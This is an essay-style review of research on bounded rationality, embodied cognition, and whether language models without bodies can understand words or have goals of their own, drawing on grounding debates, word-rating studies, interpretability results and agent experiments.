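In *Bounded rationality, enactive problem solving, and the neuroscience of social interaction* (2023), Viale, Gallagher and Vittorio Gallese combine Simon's work on problem solving with embodied cognition. They argue that expected-utility theory applies only once an agent has a list of options, whereas the hard part of most difficult problems is working out what the problem is and what one could try. Simon had made much the same point about architects, whose early drawings lead them to requirements that nobody had thought of.

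In "enactive problem solving", people evaluate their options while acting on them. A cook trying to reproduce a dish without the recipe, for example, tastes the sauce, adds lemon, tastes it again and decides that it needed salt. Her next options depend on what is in the kitchen, her skill and what she feels like doing. Viale and Gallagher allow for deliberation, but they expect much of it to happen while people work on the task and talk to others.

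Viale and colleagues also distrust the evidence that people choose badly. Psychologists have often asked volunteers to read a description of a bet and answer once, so the volunteers could not learn from the results. The cook would also do badly if she had to decide how much lemon to add before tasting anything.

They also claim that the expected-utility model does not match how people act in any problem, from opening a door to making a financial investment. This goes too far. The cook finds out in seconds whether the lemon helped, but someone who chooses a pension at 30 may not learn how well she chose until she is 65. She can't test several pensions in turn, so she has to forecast how each would turn out.

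Viale and colleagues give forecasting little importance, but one of the experiments they cite suggests that it matters. In 2015 Keren Haroush and Ziv Williams recorded neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex of macaques that had to decide whether to cooperate with each other. Some of these neurons reflected the partner's decision before the monkey could have known it. A monkey that anticipates its partner's choice is forecasting, even if it also learns from what happens next.

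Their case is stronger against a psychology that treats each term of the formula as a mental step than against the formula itself. They also leave open whether Simon's theory can be restated without any computation, so they need not hold the radical position.

### How an agent could be wrong

A theory of rationality must allow for irrationality. Simon's theory does, because a shortcut can be wrong for its surroundings. The ant's method of measuring a nest would mislead it if rain had washed away half the trail. Petracca admits that the radical version has no existing benchmark of this kind, which he calls both a privilege and a burden.

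Gallagher's emphasis on skill suggests that a movement could be irrational when it fits its object badly, as when a hand closes too early on a cup. But a smoker who has resolved to quit may reach for a cigarette with perfect skill, and we would still ask whether she is being rational.

Merleau-Ponty thought that rationality appears when people's perspectives blend and their perceptions confirm one another, so nobody can assess it from outside. This may explain how a family comes to a shared view of a problem. It works less well for buyers in a housing bubble, who confirm one another's opinions until prices collapse.

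Radicals can also bring back adaptation as a standard, as Petracca thinks Rolla does. An agent can then be wrong, but by a standard close to Simon's. Or they can borrow Dewey's idea of testing a value judgment by living by it. That can also expose mistakes, but only late, and the experience may have changed the tastes the person uses to judge the result. This doesn't prove that the radical version can't have its own standard, but for now two of its supporters could disagree about whether the smoker is irrational and have no agreed way to settle the question.

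### Money pumps and small worlds

The standard theory does have a definite test, consistency, and a well-known argument that failing it can be expensive. Suppose a woman prefers an opera ticket to a film ticket, a film ticket to a concert ticket, and a concert ticket to an opera ticket. Her preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity. Suppose also that she starts with a concert ticket and £30, and will pay £1 to exchange any ticket for one she prefers.

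Suppose a woman has a concert ticket and £30. A dealer sells her a film ticket for the concert ticket and £1, then an opera ticket for the film ticket and £1, then the original concert ticket for the opera ticket and £1. She now has the concert ticket and £27. After ten rounds she has the concert ticket and no money. Philosophers call this a money pump.

She might notice the trick after the first round, or see it coming and refuse to trade. Defenders of transitivity have designed pumps that work on some agents who look ahead, but these pumps require further assumptions about how those agents plan. The basic argument also assumes that her preferences stay the same while she trades. If she wanted the film on Monday, the opera on Tuesday and the concert on Wednesday, she paid £3 to get what she wanted each time. A pragmatist who thinks that wants develop during action therefore has no reason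 to think the pump works on everyone whose choices go in a circle.

Consistency is also a weak requirement. A fielder who would rather drop every ball than catch one meets it if he keeps to this preference. He would be a poor fielder by Simon's standard, but that standard provides no way to compare catching the ball with protecting an injured knee. The standard theory can help with that comparison if he can say what the possible outcomes are and how much each one matters.

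Savage saw how much this last condition requires. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. She can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The egg is either good or rotten, so her three options give six possible outcomes, and she knows them all in advance, as Savage's "small worlds" require. Savage compared his theory to the proverb "look before you leap", but thought it would be ridiculous to follow that advice to the point of planning one's whole life in advance.

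The cook with the unknown sauce is not in a small world, because she may not have thought of the ingredient it needs. A theorist can often build a small world around a problem, as Belousov and colleagues did when they represented everything unpredictable about the ball's flight as random noise. That is reasonable for gusts of wind, but it would not prepare the fielder for a spectator who leans over the fence and catches the ball. An agent can be consistent about all the outcomes she has listed and still do badly because of one she hasn't.

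### The as-if defence

Economists who favour the as-if reading can reply that much of this criticism does not apply to them. In 1948 Savage and the economist Milton Friedman compared the people in their theory to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of the balls' paths, though he may know none of it. They thought a theory of choice should likewise be judged by its predictions.

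If an economist wants to know only where fielders will go, and a formula predicts this correctly, it doesn't matter how the fielders do it. This is a good answer to the complaint that people do not calculate expected utilities. The simulated outfielder strengthens it by showing in detail how a rule of thumb and a full calculation can produce the same run. The same argument also answers much of what Viale and colleagues say about psychological processes.

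The problem with this defence is that a theorist who may choose the utilities afterwards can describe almost any behaviour as maximising. If we assign a utility of 1 to every act a person performs and 0 to every act she avoids, she maximises utility whatever she does. Even the woman with the tickets counts as a maximiser if we say that she likes variety, so that a concert after an opera differs from the concert she gave up. That may be true of her, but if we can always redescribe the options in this way, the money pump no longer shows that anyone is irrational.

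Pursuit is a less artificial case. *Solvable models of learning to pursue a moving target* (2026) derives the best way to pursue a target that moves at a constant velocity. If there is no penalty for being far from the target during the pursuit, the best policy is to head straight for the place where the two will meet. If there is a penalty, the best policy shifts towards chasing the target where it is now. An observer could therefore call an animal's pursuit optimal whether it chases its prey or cuts it off.

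The claim becomes informative when the theorist sets the costs using independent evidence. Belousov and colleagues took their model fielder's running speeds from sprinting records, including records for running backwards, so they could not make the fielder fast enough to reach every ball. It therefore matters that the fielder turns its back to some balls and not others.

Predicting behaviour in new situations takes more than a good summary of past behaviour. The gaze rule and the predictive model of Aguado and López-Moliner describe catches under normal gravity almost equally well, but they predict different behaviour when gravity is 10% stronger. Someone who had only summarised catches on Earth would have no reason to prefer either prediction. To choose, she would have to guess what process catchers use, which the as-if reading was supposed to make unnecessary.

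Economists face the same difficulty in more ordinary cases. The choices of the woman on her way to dinner showed where a cab stood between a wet walk and a dry one. If the city now opens a tram line that is dry, cheap and crowded, those choices don't give a number for the tram. An economist can estimate one by assuming that she values staying dry, saving money and having room to sit, and that these matter as much to her on a tram as in a cab. The estimate may be good, but it depends on a view of what she cares about, and her past choices between walking and taking a cab may fit several such views.

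## Whether a system without a body can understand

A large language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. It can explain as clearly as the woman on her way to dinner why she might take a cab, but unlike her, it has never felt rain. Many embodied-cognition researchers doubt that it understands its own explanation.

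A body might contribute to understanding in three ways. It gives a person sensations and movements, such as the feel of wet shoes. It puts her in causal contact with what her words refer to, so that rain itself causes many of her thoughts about rain. It also gives her a life that can go well or badly, so getting soaked matters to her. Whether anything can matter to a system without such a life is mainly a question about goals. Sensation and causal contact bear more directly on understanding, and a person can have one without the other. Someone blind from birth can talk about a particular red door without having seen red, while someone who hallucinates a red door has the sensation when no door is there.

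### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Every unfamiliar word leads to a definition made up of other unfamiliar words. Harnad thought that the symbol-processing programs of his day were in the same position:

1. Such a program handles symbols only by their shapes and by rules for combining them.
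2. It can therefore connect a symbol only with other symbols.
3. Connections among symbols never lead to the things the symbols are about.
4. So the symbols have meaning only for the people who read them.

Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. He thought a machine with senses could solve it. A neural network might learn to pick out horses and stripes from sensory input, and a program could then define "zebra" as a striped horse. In *Language writ large*, he holds that language models completely lack this connection with the senses, and suggests that some of their coherence comes from constraints present in language at a very large scale.

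A huge collection of text has far more structure than a dictionary, but that structure does not determine what the words refer to. Suppose someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written. A model trained on the altered texts would learn the same patterns as one trained on the originals, with the two labels exchanged, so something other than those patterns must connect the word "left" to the direction.

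In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders. The argument behind the story runs as follows:

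1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what speakers use it to convey, which usually concerns something outside language.
2. Text gives a learner the expressions without the speakers' intentions or the things they have in mind.
3. Nobody could work out the relation from the expressions alone.
4. So a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the expressions mean.

Bender and Koller predicted that the octopus would be exposed when an islander asked how to build a coconut catapult or fend off a bear with a few sticks, because it would have no useful reply. Language models now answer such questions well, so this prediction has failed. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, therefore retell the story with an octopus that may never be exposed, but whose replies still seem to mean nothing to it. No success by a model could refute this version,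 but for the same reason no conversation could be evidence for or against it.

### Reference through testimony

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that the octopus story misleads us about reference. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. A word may be linked to sensory images, to other words, to a database of facts, or to the common ground that two speakers establish in conversation. Each of these links the word to another representation, whose own connection to the world needs explaining. Only the fifth kind, "referential grounding", connects a representation to the thing it is about.

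A thought experiment about brain implants illustrates the difference between sensation and reference. Suppose the implants recorded everything that millions of people ever saw, heard, felt and did, and engineers trained a network to predict how the recordings continue. The network would link words with sensations in rich detail. But like a language model, it would have learned only from records of people's interactions with the world. If a written description of rain can't connect a system with rain, it is not obvious why a recording of how rain feels should.

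On their account, which builds on theories of content such as Millikan's and Shea's, an inner state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and exists because it carried that information, whether through evolution, learning or training. Language models can carry such information indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it. A model that learns from what people write about uranium gets information about it through the same chain of testimony.

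Coelho Mollo and Millière point to reinforcement learning from human feedback as the history of selection. People rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness, and engineers adjust the model to produce answers that would rank higher. Inner states that help it answer truthfully tend to survive this training. If the model later gives a false answer, it has failed at something the training selected it to do, so it can be wrong about the world as well as about which word comes next.

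The weak point is that people reward answers they believe, which may be false. If most raters think astronauts on the Moon can see the Great Wall of China, training favours saying so, and the model's function may be only to produce what raters accept. Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that raters' beliefs mostly depend on the facts, and that a frog's visual system also evolved through an imperfect signal. Their case is stronger where the reward doesn't depend on a rater's opinion, as when engineers reward a model for writing code that runs correctly.

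Their claim is also modest, since they do not say that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) objects that it is then unclear what reference achieves. One answer is that reference separates being wrong about uranium from not talking about uranium at all. A student who thinks uranium is a gas refers to it but understands little about it. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, rejects the account altogether and treats grounding as something organisms achieve by encountering a world that matters to them. On that view, neither testimony nor a camera could ground the words of a system that has no life in which things matter to it.

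### Borrowed grounding

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. The models use connections between words and things that people made by seeing and handling the things, and by answering to one another for what they claimed.

Floridi and colleagues compare two ways of getting from a question to claims about the world. A person can consult reliable texts and interpret them, or prompt a model and interpret its answer. Let $h$ be the person's situation, including the question and what she already knows. $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ is the set of claims that a suitably idealised person could draw from reliable texts, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ is the set of claims that people read in the model's answer. The model is sound in that situation if

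$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

which means that its answer contains nothing the texts don't support. Any other answer counts as a hallucination. In one of their examples, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. It would have failed the test even if it had given the real policy as well. A customer-service chatbot that correctly explains how to write a computer program also fails, because its company's documents contain nothing about programming.

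Their diagram of the two routes shows an arrow for experience from people to the world, but none from the model. Leaving out that arrow illustrates their conclusion but does not prove it. Coelho Mollo and Millière would give the model a longer arrow that passes through the people who wrote the texts. In a 2026 blog post that shares the title of their paper, they accept that the models' complete dependence on humans to connect them to the world is a substantial difference from animals. The two sides therefore agree about most of the facts, but disagree about whether a connection that depends entirely on other people can be the model's own. The uranium example suggests that dependence alone does not rule this out. But a person who learns about uranium from a book already knows words like "heavy" and "metal" from lifting things, while a model trained only on text has learned no words that way.

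Floridi and colleagues do not think that giving the model a camera would be enough. They regard a digital image as one more representation that people have made, and they say that even a robot processes sensor data without the kind of experience people have. This argument may also rule out understanding in humans, since a human brain also gets its information about the world as signals from the eyes and skin. If the difference is that people consciously experience what those signals convey, the argument is now about consciousness rather than contact with the world, and we can't tell whether a robot is conscious from a diagram of who consults which texts.

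### Acting in digital surroundings

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, agree with Harnad that symbols must be connected to something outside them, but deny that the connection has to be physical. They define embodiment as presence in physical space, and they call an agent intelligent if it has motivation, can predict, understands causes and learns from experience. They argue that an agent could have each of these without a body.

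Some argue that prediction does not need grounding, since language models predict text well without it. Motivation requires some states to be better than others, and something outside the symbols must determine which. To understand causes, an agent has to act and observe what changes, but it can do this by working with computer files as well as in a kitchen. Learning from experience requires feedback, which a system can get without a body, as programs did when they reached superhuman skill at chess and Go by trial and error.

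The emphasis on acting recalls the experiment with two kittens in a drum, where one walked and the other was carried in a basket. Only the kitten that walked learned to guide its paws by sight. A model that has only read text is like the carried kitten, while one that runs its own code, reads the error message and tries again is more like the kitten that walked.

Ma and Narayanan imagine an agent that has to earn money online, perhaps by selling small programs, while a human helper follows its instructions to transfer money and verify an identity. As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, systems that combine language models with memory, tools and code execution are now common, so most of this is now plausible. The helper weakens the example a little because she does the tasks that require a legal person with a face and an address.

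The conclusion also depends on how intelligence is defined, which is a more serious difficulty. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may need a body but argue that intelligence doesn't need physical intuition. This seems right for a task like selling software, but less clearly so for understanding the sentence "The cup was too full to carry upstairs."

### How models and people rate words

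If understanding draws on sensation and movement, systems that lack both should differ from people most on words related to seeing, smelling or kicking. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with about 4,442 words. They took existing ratings from two surveys, of 829 and 3,500 people, and gave four language models the same instructions as the survey participants.

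The ratings used 18 scales. Seven covered properties such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture a word's meaning is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a particular sense, including sensation inside the body. Five measured how much they experience it through actions of a particular body part, such as the foot or the mouth. For each scale and model, Xu and colleagues compared how closely the model agreed with individual people with how closely individual people agreed with each other. The table shows the number of cases in which they found no reliable sign that the model agreed less.

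| Scales | Comparisons | Model agreed as well as another person | Of these, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | 28 | 16 | 7 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 | 2 |

Only GPT-4 had any success on the scales related to the senses and movement. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports a median correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's average ratings of 0.77 on the scales unrelated to the senses or movement and 0.57 on the others. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the words in exactly the same order.

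GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned only from text. The more closely a scale was related to sight, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 and Gemini on PaLM. Xu and colleagues suggest that visual training helped, though they acknowledge that the companies disclosed too little about the models for them to isolate its effect.

Low agreement might mean that a model lacks the relevant experience, but it might also mean that the model makes poor use of what it has learned from text. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of some English words and tested it on 1,572 others. They measured whether words with similar links to the senses and movement in people's ratings also had similar links in the model's. Agreement rose from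 0.19 to 0.72, although the model still had no body.

To estimate how much people use their feet when they garden, the model must have drawn on something it had already learned about gardening, because learning how people rate "kick" would not be enough. Even training on Dutch ratings that covered only the senses improved its agreement with people about movement in English, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on the same kind of information in a question-and-answer format helped much less, so part of the gain probably came from learning to use the rating scale.

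This result makes it harder to infer from poor ratings that a system needs a body. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) observe in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations* that language may already encode so much sensory information that we can't draw a clear line between what people learn from words and what they learn from their senses. The result also complicates the explanation based on visual training. GPT-4o-mini can process images, but before the extra training its ratings for sight correlated with people's at −0.08, compared with 0.76 for GPT-4 in the earlier study. The two studies used different methods and sets of words, but evidently a model can learn from pictures and still rate words for sight quite differently from people.

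Rating isolated words is also a rather crude test, since "bat" is linked to different sensations in a cave and on a cricket pitch. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) used a freer test, asking 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The models produced more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and inner states. In a word-by-word comparison of the mix of properties, no model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while two groups of people would reach about 0.97. A second experiment with other words gave similar results, and larger models did not reliably do better.

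When the same models instead rated 751 nouns directly on 14 scales, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. The models can evidently report how strongly people connect a word with emotion, but they seldom mention emotion unprompted. Perhaps they have no feelings to mention, or perhaps companies train chatbots to be informative, so a question about justice gets something like an encyclopedia entry. Comparing models before and after that training would help distinguish between these explanations.

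Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, discuss a more direct visual test. People easily recognise a human figure from a few dots marking its joints, but Gemini 2.0 failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better, though it could still make errors when the figure was slightly rotated, and one model described a rotated figure as a constellation. Kadambi and colleagues, who include Antonio Damasio, expect better training to remove such errors. They object mainly that a model can describe hunger and heat without ever needing food or feeling warm, which better scores on the dot test would not change.

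### Understanding sentences by simulating movement

Ratings and lists show what people associate with a word, which may not be what they use to understand it. In 2002 the psychologists Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak reported that people use their motor systems. Participants judged whether sentences made sense and answered by moving a hand towards the body or away from it. They were faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as moving away from the body after reading "Close the drawer." Glenberg and Kaschak inferred that people understand such a sentence partly by simulating the action. Psychologists call this the action-sentence compatibility effect, and it became standard evidence that language depends on the body.

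In 2022, Richard Morey and colleagues, including Glenberg and Kaschak, published a much larger test of the action-sentence compatibility effect, with the method and analysis fixed in advance. None of the 18 participating laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero.

They tested only one version of the effect, and other evidence remains. Brain-imaging studies have found that words such as "kick" activate areas involved in moving the legs. But that activity could follow understanding instead of producing it, and an effect on behaviour would have been good evidence that it contributes to understanding. Without that effect, we have less reason to think that a system must be able to close a drawer to understand a sentence about closing one.

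Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision responded to colour concepts much as sighted people did. Lacking a sense, then, need not prevent someone from learning the words associated with it. But these people had other senses, so the studies don't show whether someone could learn those words without any senses.

### Models of the world inside language models

A language model might answer questions about a city by using something like an inner map, or by using a very large number of associations between phrases. To find out which, researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to work out some fact from the model's internal activity. A successful probe may show only that the activity varies with the fact, not that the model uses it to answer, so researchers can also alter the activity and see whether the output changes as it should.

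In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues probed and altered the internal activity of a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello. The network received only lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, yet the probes could recover which discs lay on which squares. When the researchers altered the activity as though one disc had changed colour, the network predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the network represented discs as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than simply as black or white.

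This inner board seems to pass Ramsey's test for representations, because its match with the state of the game helps explain which moves the network predicts. Coelho Mollo and Millière think such results suggest that prediction alone can sometimes secure reference, at least in a domain with formal rules. They add that models may divide the world in ways quite unfamiliar to people. A mild example would be recording discs by whether they belong to the player whose turn it is.

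Researchers have since found comparable inner states in models that handle ordinary language. In 2025 a team at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found that activity representing Texas arose before the model answered. When they replaced it with activity representing California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin." This result is hard to explain if the model was just completing a familiar phrase. Chlapanis and colleagues found patterns of activity in Google's Gemma models that tracked people's ratings for qualities such as sensation and social life. Strengthening one of these patterns made a model list more properties of the corresponding kind.

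Floridi and colleagues describe another experiment, in which the symbols for a scene were kept separate from ordinary words. A matching scene made a word easier for the model to predict, by more than the word's usual co-occurrences could explain. The model's predictions got worse when the researchers disabled some of the parts that carried scene information to the place where it predicts the next word. Floridi and colleagues accept the result but reply that the model has linked one set of representations with another and still has no access to the world.

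Other results show that such inner models can be patchy. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did accurately. When they trained it further to predict the forces acting on the planets, it did not arrive at Newton's law of gravity, and its answers implied laws that made no physical sense. An accurate predictor therefore need not contain the model a physicist would use. Having a body does not guarantee that model either, since baseball players reach a ball without working out the laws that govern its flight.

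### Robots that learn language first

Children handle objects long before they can talk about them, but many recent robots learn in the opposite order. In 2023 Google DeepMind took models already trained on text and images and trained them further on recordings of robot arms, with each movement encoded as a string of numbers. The resulting system, RT-2, could apply its earlier training to tasks that no robot had demonstrated. When researchers asked what could serve as an improvised hammer, it picked out a rock.

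RT-2 had learned what hammers are for without ever using one. On Harnad's view, its word "hammer" would connect to hammers only after engineers linked it to cameras and arms. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say the word could already refer to hammers. They think attaching a language model to a separate system that moves a robot adds nothing to what the model's words refer to. They see a more important change in newer systems, such as Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π models, which train on language, images, and the robot's joint positions and movements. Some of these systems' inner states survive training because they help the robot act successfully. This is close to Dewey's circuit of seeing and reaching, although the engineers decide what counts as success.

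What these robots learned from text and images helps them act, which counts against the idea that concepts are worthless until a body has formed them. The robots also support a more modest claim about skill, that learning about a task from text and images is not enough to be able to do it. Their networks had presumably been trained on many instructions for folding shirts, but engineers still had to record many hours of robot movements before the machines could fold one.

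We don't yet know how much learning to control a body improves a model's understanding of objects. In 2025 researchers at Physical Intelligence reported that the part of a network that generates smooth movements could damage what the rest had learned from text and images, so they blocked its training errors from altering the rest. We would expect a child who learns to grasp things to gain a better idea of what a cup is. Researchers could look for the same effect in robots by asking a model about weight, balance and grip before and after it learns to control an arm. If its answers improved for objects the arm had never touched, and improved more than they did after it watched videos of the same movements, then controlling the arm would have taught it something it didn't learn from the videos.

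### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that became the most famous open problem in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof found with Claude, Anthropic's language model. The proof was in a form that a computer could check step by step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

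If abstract reasoning required a body, Claude should not have been able to help prove the Riemann hypothesis. A defender of that view could reply that Alpöge, who has a body, guided the work. But *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One could also deny that Claude was reasoning, since a proof can be correct whatever produced it, and the program that checked this one presumably understands nothing. But finding the steps of a proof is much harder than checking them, and anyone who says that Claude found them without reasoning needs to explain what mathematicians do that Claude did not.

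Claude's success at mathematics does not refute a narrower claim. In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued that people build mathematical ideas out of bodily ones, such as putting objects into piles or walking along a path. Claude learned mathematics from people with bodies, so its success shows that a system without a body can inherit and extend such ideas. Whether anyone without a body could have come up with them remains an open question.

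The proof also raises a difficulty for Floridi and colleagues, who judge a model's answers by what an idealised person could conclude from reliable texts. If that person can conclude only what mathematicians had already established, a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis counts as a hallucination. If she can conclude anything that follows from established mathematics, the proof meets their standard, but then a model with borrowed grounding has found something in the texts that no actual reader had found. They could accept this, because finding a new theorem does not involve new contact with the world.

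The same point limits what we can conclude from the proof about understanding rain. Nobody has causal contact with a prime number, so mathematicians have no advantage over Claude in that respect. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a logical word such as "and" may get its whole meaning from its relations with other words, and much of mathematics may work in a similar way. For example, $i$ and $-i$ are both square roots of −1. If someone exchanged the two throughout mathematics, every theorem would remain true, and mathematicians would have no need to decide which was really $i$. But if someone exchanged "left" and "right" throughout the texts, a driver who followed their directions would end up on the wrong street.

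## Whether a system without a body can have goals

Levent Alpöge wanted to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Whether Claude wanted to prove it too depends on what we mean by having a goal. An assigned objective is set from outside, as when someone sets a thermostat to 20 degrees or engineers train a network to predict the next word. An attributed goal is one that an observer ascribes to a system to predict its behaviour, as Dennett recommended with the intentional stance. A system has a goal of its own if success or failure matters to the system itself. A woman who crosses the road to buy bread has such a goal, since she will go hungry if the shop is shut.

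Programmers give a chess computer the objective of winning, and its opponents predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win, but nothing seems to go badly for the computer when it loses. The objective someone is given can also differ from the goal that others attribute to them. A salesman whose manager tells him to sell as much as possible may work just hard enough to keep his job, and colleagues who know this will predict his behaviour better than the manager does.

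Enactivists understand cognition as the activity by which a living or self-sustaining system makes sense of its surroundings. They think that real agents need goals of their own, and they have an argument that language models have none:

1. A system has goals of its own only if some outcomes are better or worse for that system.
2. Outcomes are better or worse for a system only if it keeps itself in existence by its own activity.
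3. Language models do not keep themselves in existence.
4. So language models have no goals of their own.

### Norms from staying alive

The first premise is close to a definition, so the argument depends on the other two. The second comes from biology. In the 1970s Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described a living cell as a network of chemical reactions that makes its own parts, including the membrane that holds it together. Enactivists say that a system is autonomous if it continually produces and maintains itself in conditions where it would otherwise fall apart. This is a stricter standard than autonomy in the everyday sense, which a robot vacuum cleaner has when it works unsupervised.

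In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that self-production is not enough for a system to have goals. Self-production distinguishes living things from dead ones, but a cell could go on making its parts in the same way until conditions killed it, and nothing would have been better or worse for it along the way. He added a requirement he called adaptivity. When the system's condition drifts towards the limits of what it can survive, the system must act to move away from them. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but does nothing to find more wax when the supply runs low.

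Xabier Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde built a definition of agency on this idea in 2009. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, explain its three conditions with a bacterium that swims towards sugar:

- **Individuality:** the system produces itself and its own boundary. The bacterium makes its membrane, so nobody else has to decide where it begins and ends.
- **Normativity:** the system's need to keep going sets standards for what happens to it. Sugar is good for the bacterium, and a chemical that dissolves its membrane is bad.
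- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system is the main source of its dealings with its surroundings. The bacterium swims to the sugar. If a current carried it there, it would benefit without having acted, like a hospital patient whom a nurse turns over in bed.

A critic can ask why continuing to exist should be good for a bacterium. Enactivists answer that a bacterium's activity consists in keeping itself going, so that activity sets the standard for what is good or bad for it. This does give a standard that doesn't depend on an observer. It is less clear that a shortage of sugar matters to a bacterium in anything like the way hunger matters to a person.

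Under the definition, some creatures also count as agents even though few people would say they have beliefs or desires. Enactive agency and belief-desire agency are therefore different properties, and a system might have one without the other.

### Applying the conditions to language models

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly meet the third. A model depends on people to build it and keep it running. It is even hard to say whether the individual would be the text being processed, the mathematical operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. The standards for a model's output come from its training, which adjusts the model to reduce errors that engineers have defined.

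Critics who argue that models have no standards of their own point out that a model often finds a mistake in its answer only when someone asks. This is no longer generally true, since current models often correct themselves while working through a problem. But the critics' argument doesn't need this evidence, because a system can correct errors without having anything at stake, as a spellchecker does.

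Asymmetry requires an agent to be the source of its own activity, and a model that only answers prompts is reactive. Engineers can change this by giving the model memory, tools and a way to make and revise plans, so that its own earlier output increasingly steers what it does. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this brings the model closer to asymmetry, but they do not accept that it makes the model an agent.

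They call a language model purpose-structured because it learned from texts that people wrote for a purpose, and purpose-bounded because further training keeps its output within limits that people find sensible. In *Incorporating Machine-Others*, Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) repeat the conclusion that such systems are not purposeful.

Barandiaran and Almendros do attribute agency to a person and a model working together. They call this agency "midtended", and they think it comes closer to producing a person's intentions than any earlier tool did. Suppose a man starts an email to decline an invitation. The model suggests a sentence proposing another date, and he keeps it because it now seems to be what he wanted to say. The suggestion helped form his intention, whereas a tool like a hammer only helps people carry one out. Dewey's followers should find this easy to accept.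 If people work out their goals while they write, a model that affects the writing can affect those goals, whether or not it has goals of its own.

### Goals that serve no survival need

Many human goals have nothing to do with staying alive. People learn dead languages, and hunger strikers risk death for a cause. If norms came only from the body's need to survive, a hunger strike would have to count as a malfunction.

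Enactivists therefore allow other kinds of self-maintenance. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a person as a network of habits that keep one another going. Someone who identifies as a philosopher wants to write a good paper, and writing it helps them remain a philosopher. On this version of the second premise, a goal can help maintain an identity instead of a metabolism.

The premise that a goal preserves an identity works well for a pianist who practises every day, but less well for a woman who wants to give up smoking, since her goal is to end a habit. It is also hard to explain this way why a dying man plants an oak that only his grandchildren will see full-grown. One can say that he is maintaining his identity as a grandfather, but if we can always find some identity that a goal preserves, the premise no longer rules anything out. Defenders of the portfolio model had the same difficulty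 when they explained each new goal by an older and more general desire.

These cases would fit a weaker premise, that only a system that has to keep itself going can come to have goals, whatever those goals are about. The grandfather could then want the oak for its own sake, as long as he is the sort of creature to which things can matter. But enactivists would need to show that there is no other way to become such a creature. Every clear example so far is alive, but we would expect that either if life were necessary or if evolution had been the only process around to produce such creatures.

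### Six agents on a budget

The third premise is partly an engineering question, because someone could try to build a language agent that has to keep itself going. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Each combined a language model with memory files, tools and a budget. Every call to the model cost money, and the researchers treated an empty budget as death.

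At first, the first agent woke every five minutes and used most of its daily budget on waking and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it named itself sami and rewrote the file that describes who it is, adding a greeting to the next self that would wake and read it. The agents also wrote essays, composed music and warned one another about a fraudulent marketplace. About eleven weeks in, sami put together a book of its essays, and a stranger bought a copy for $5.

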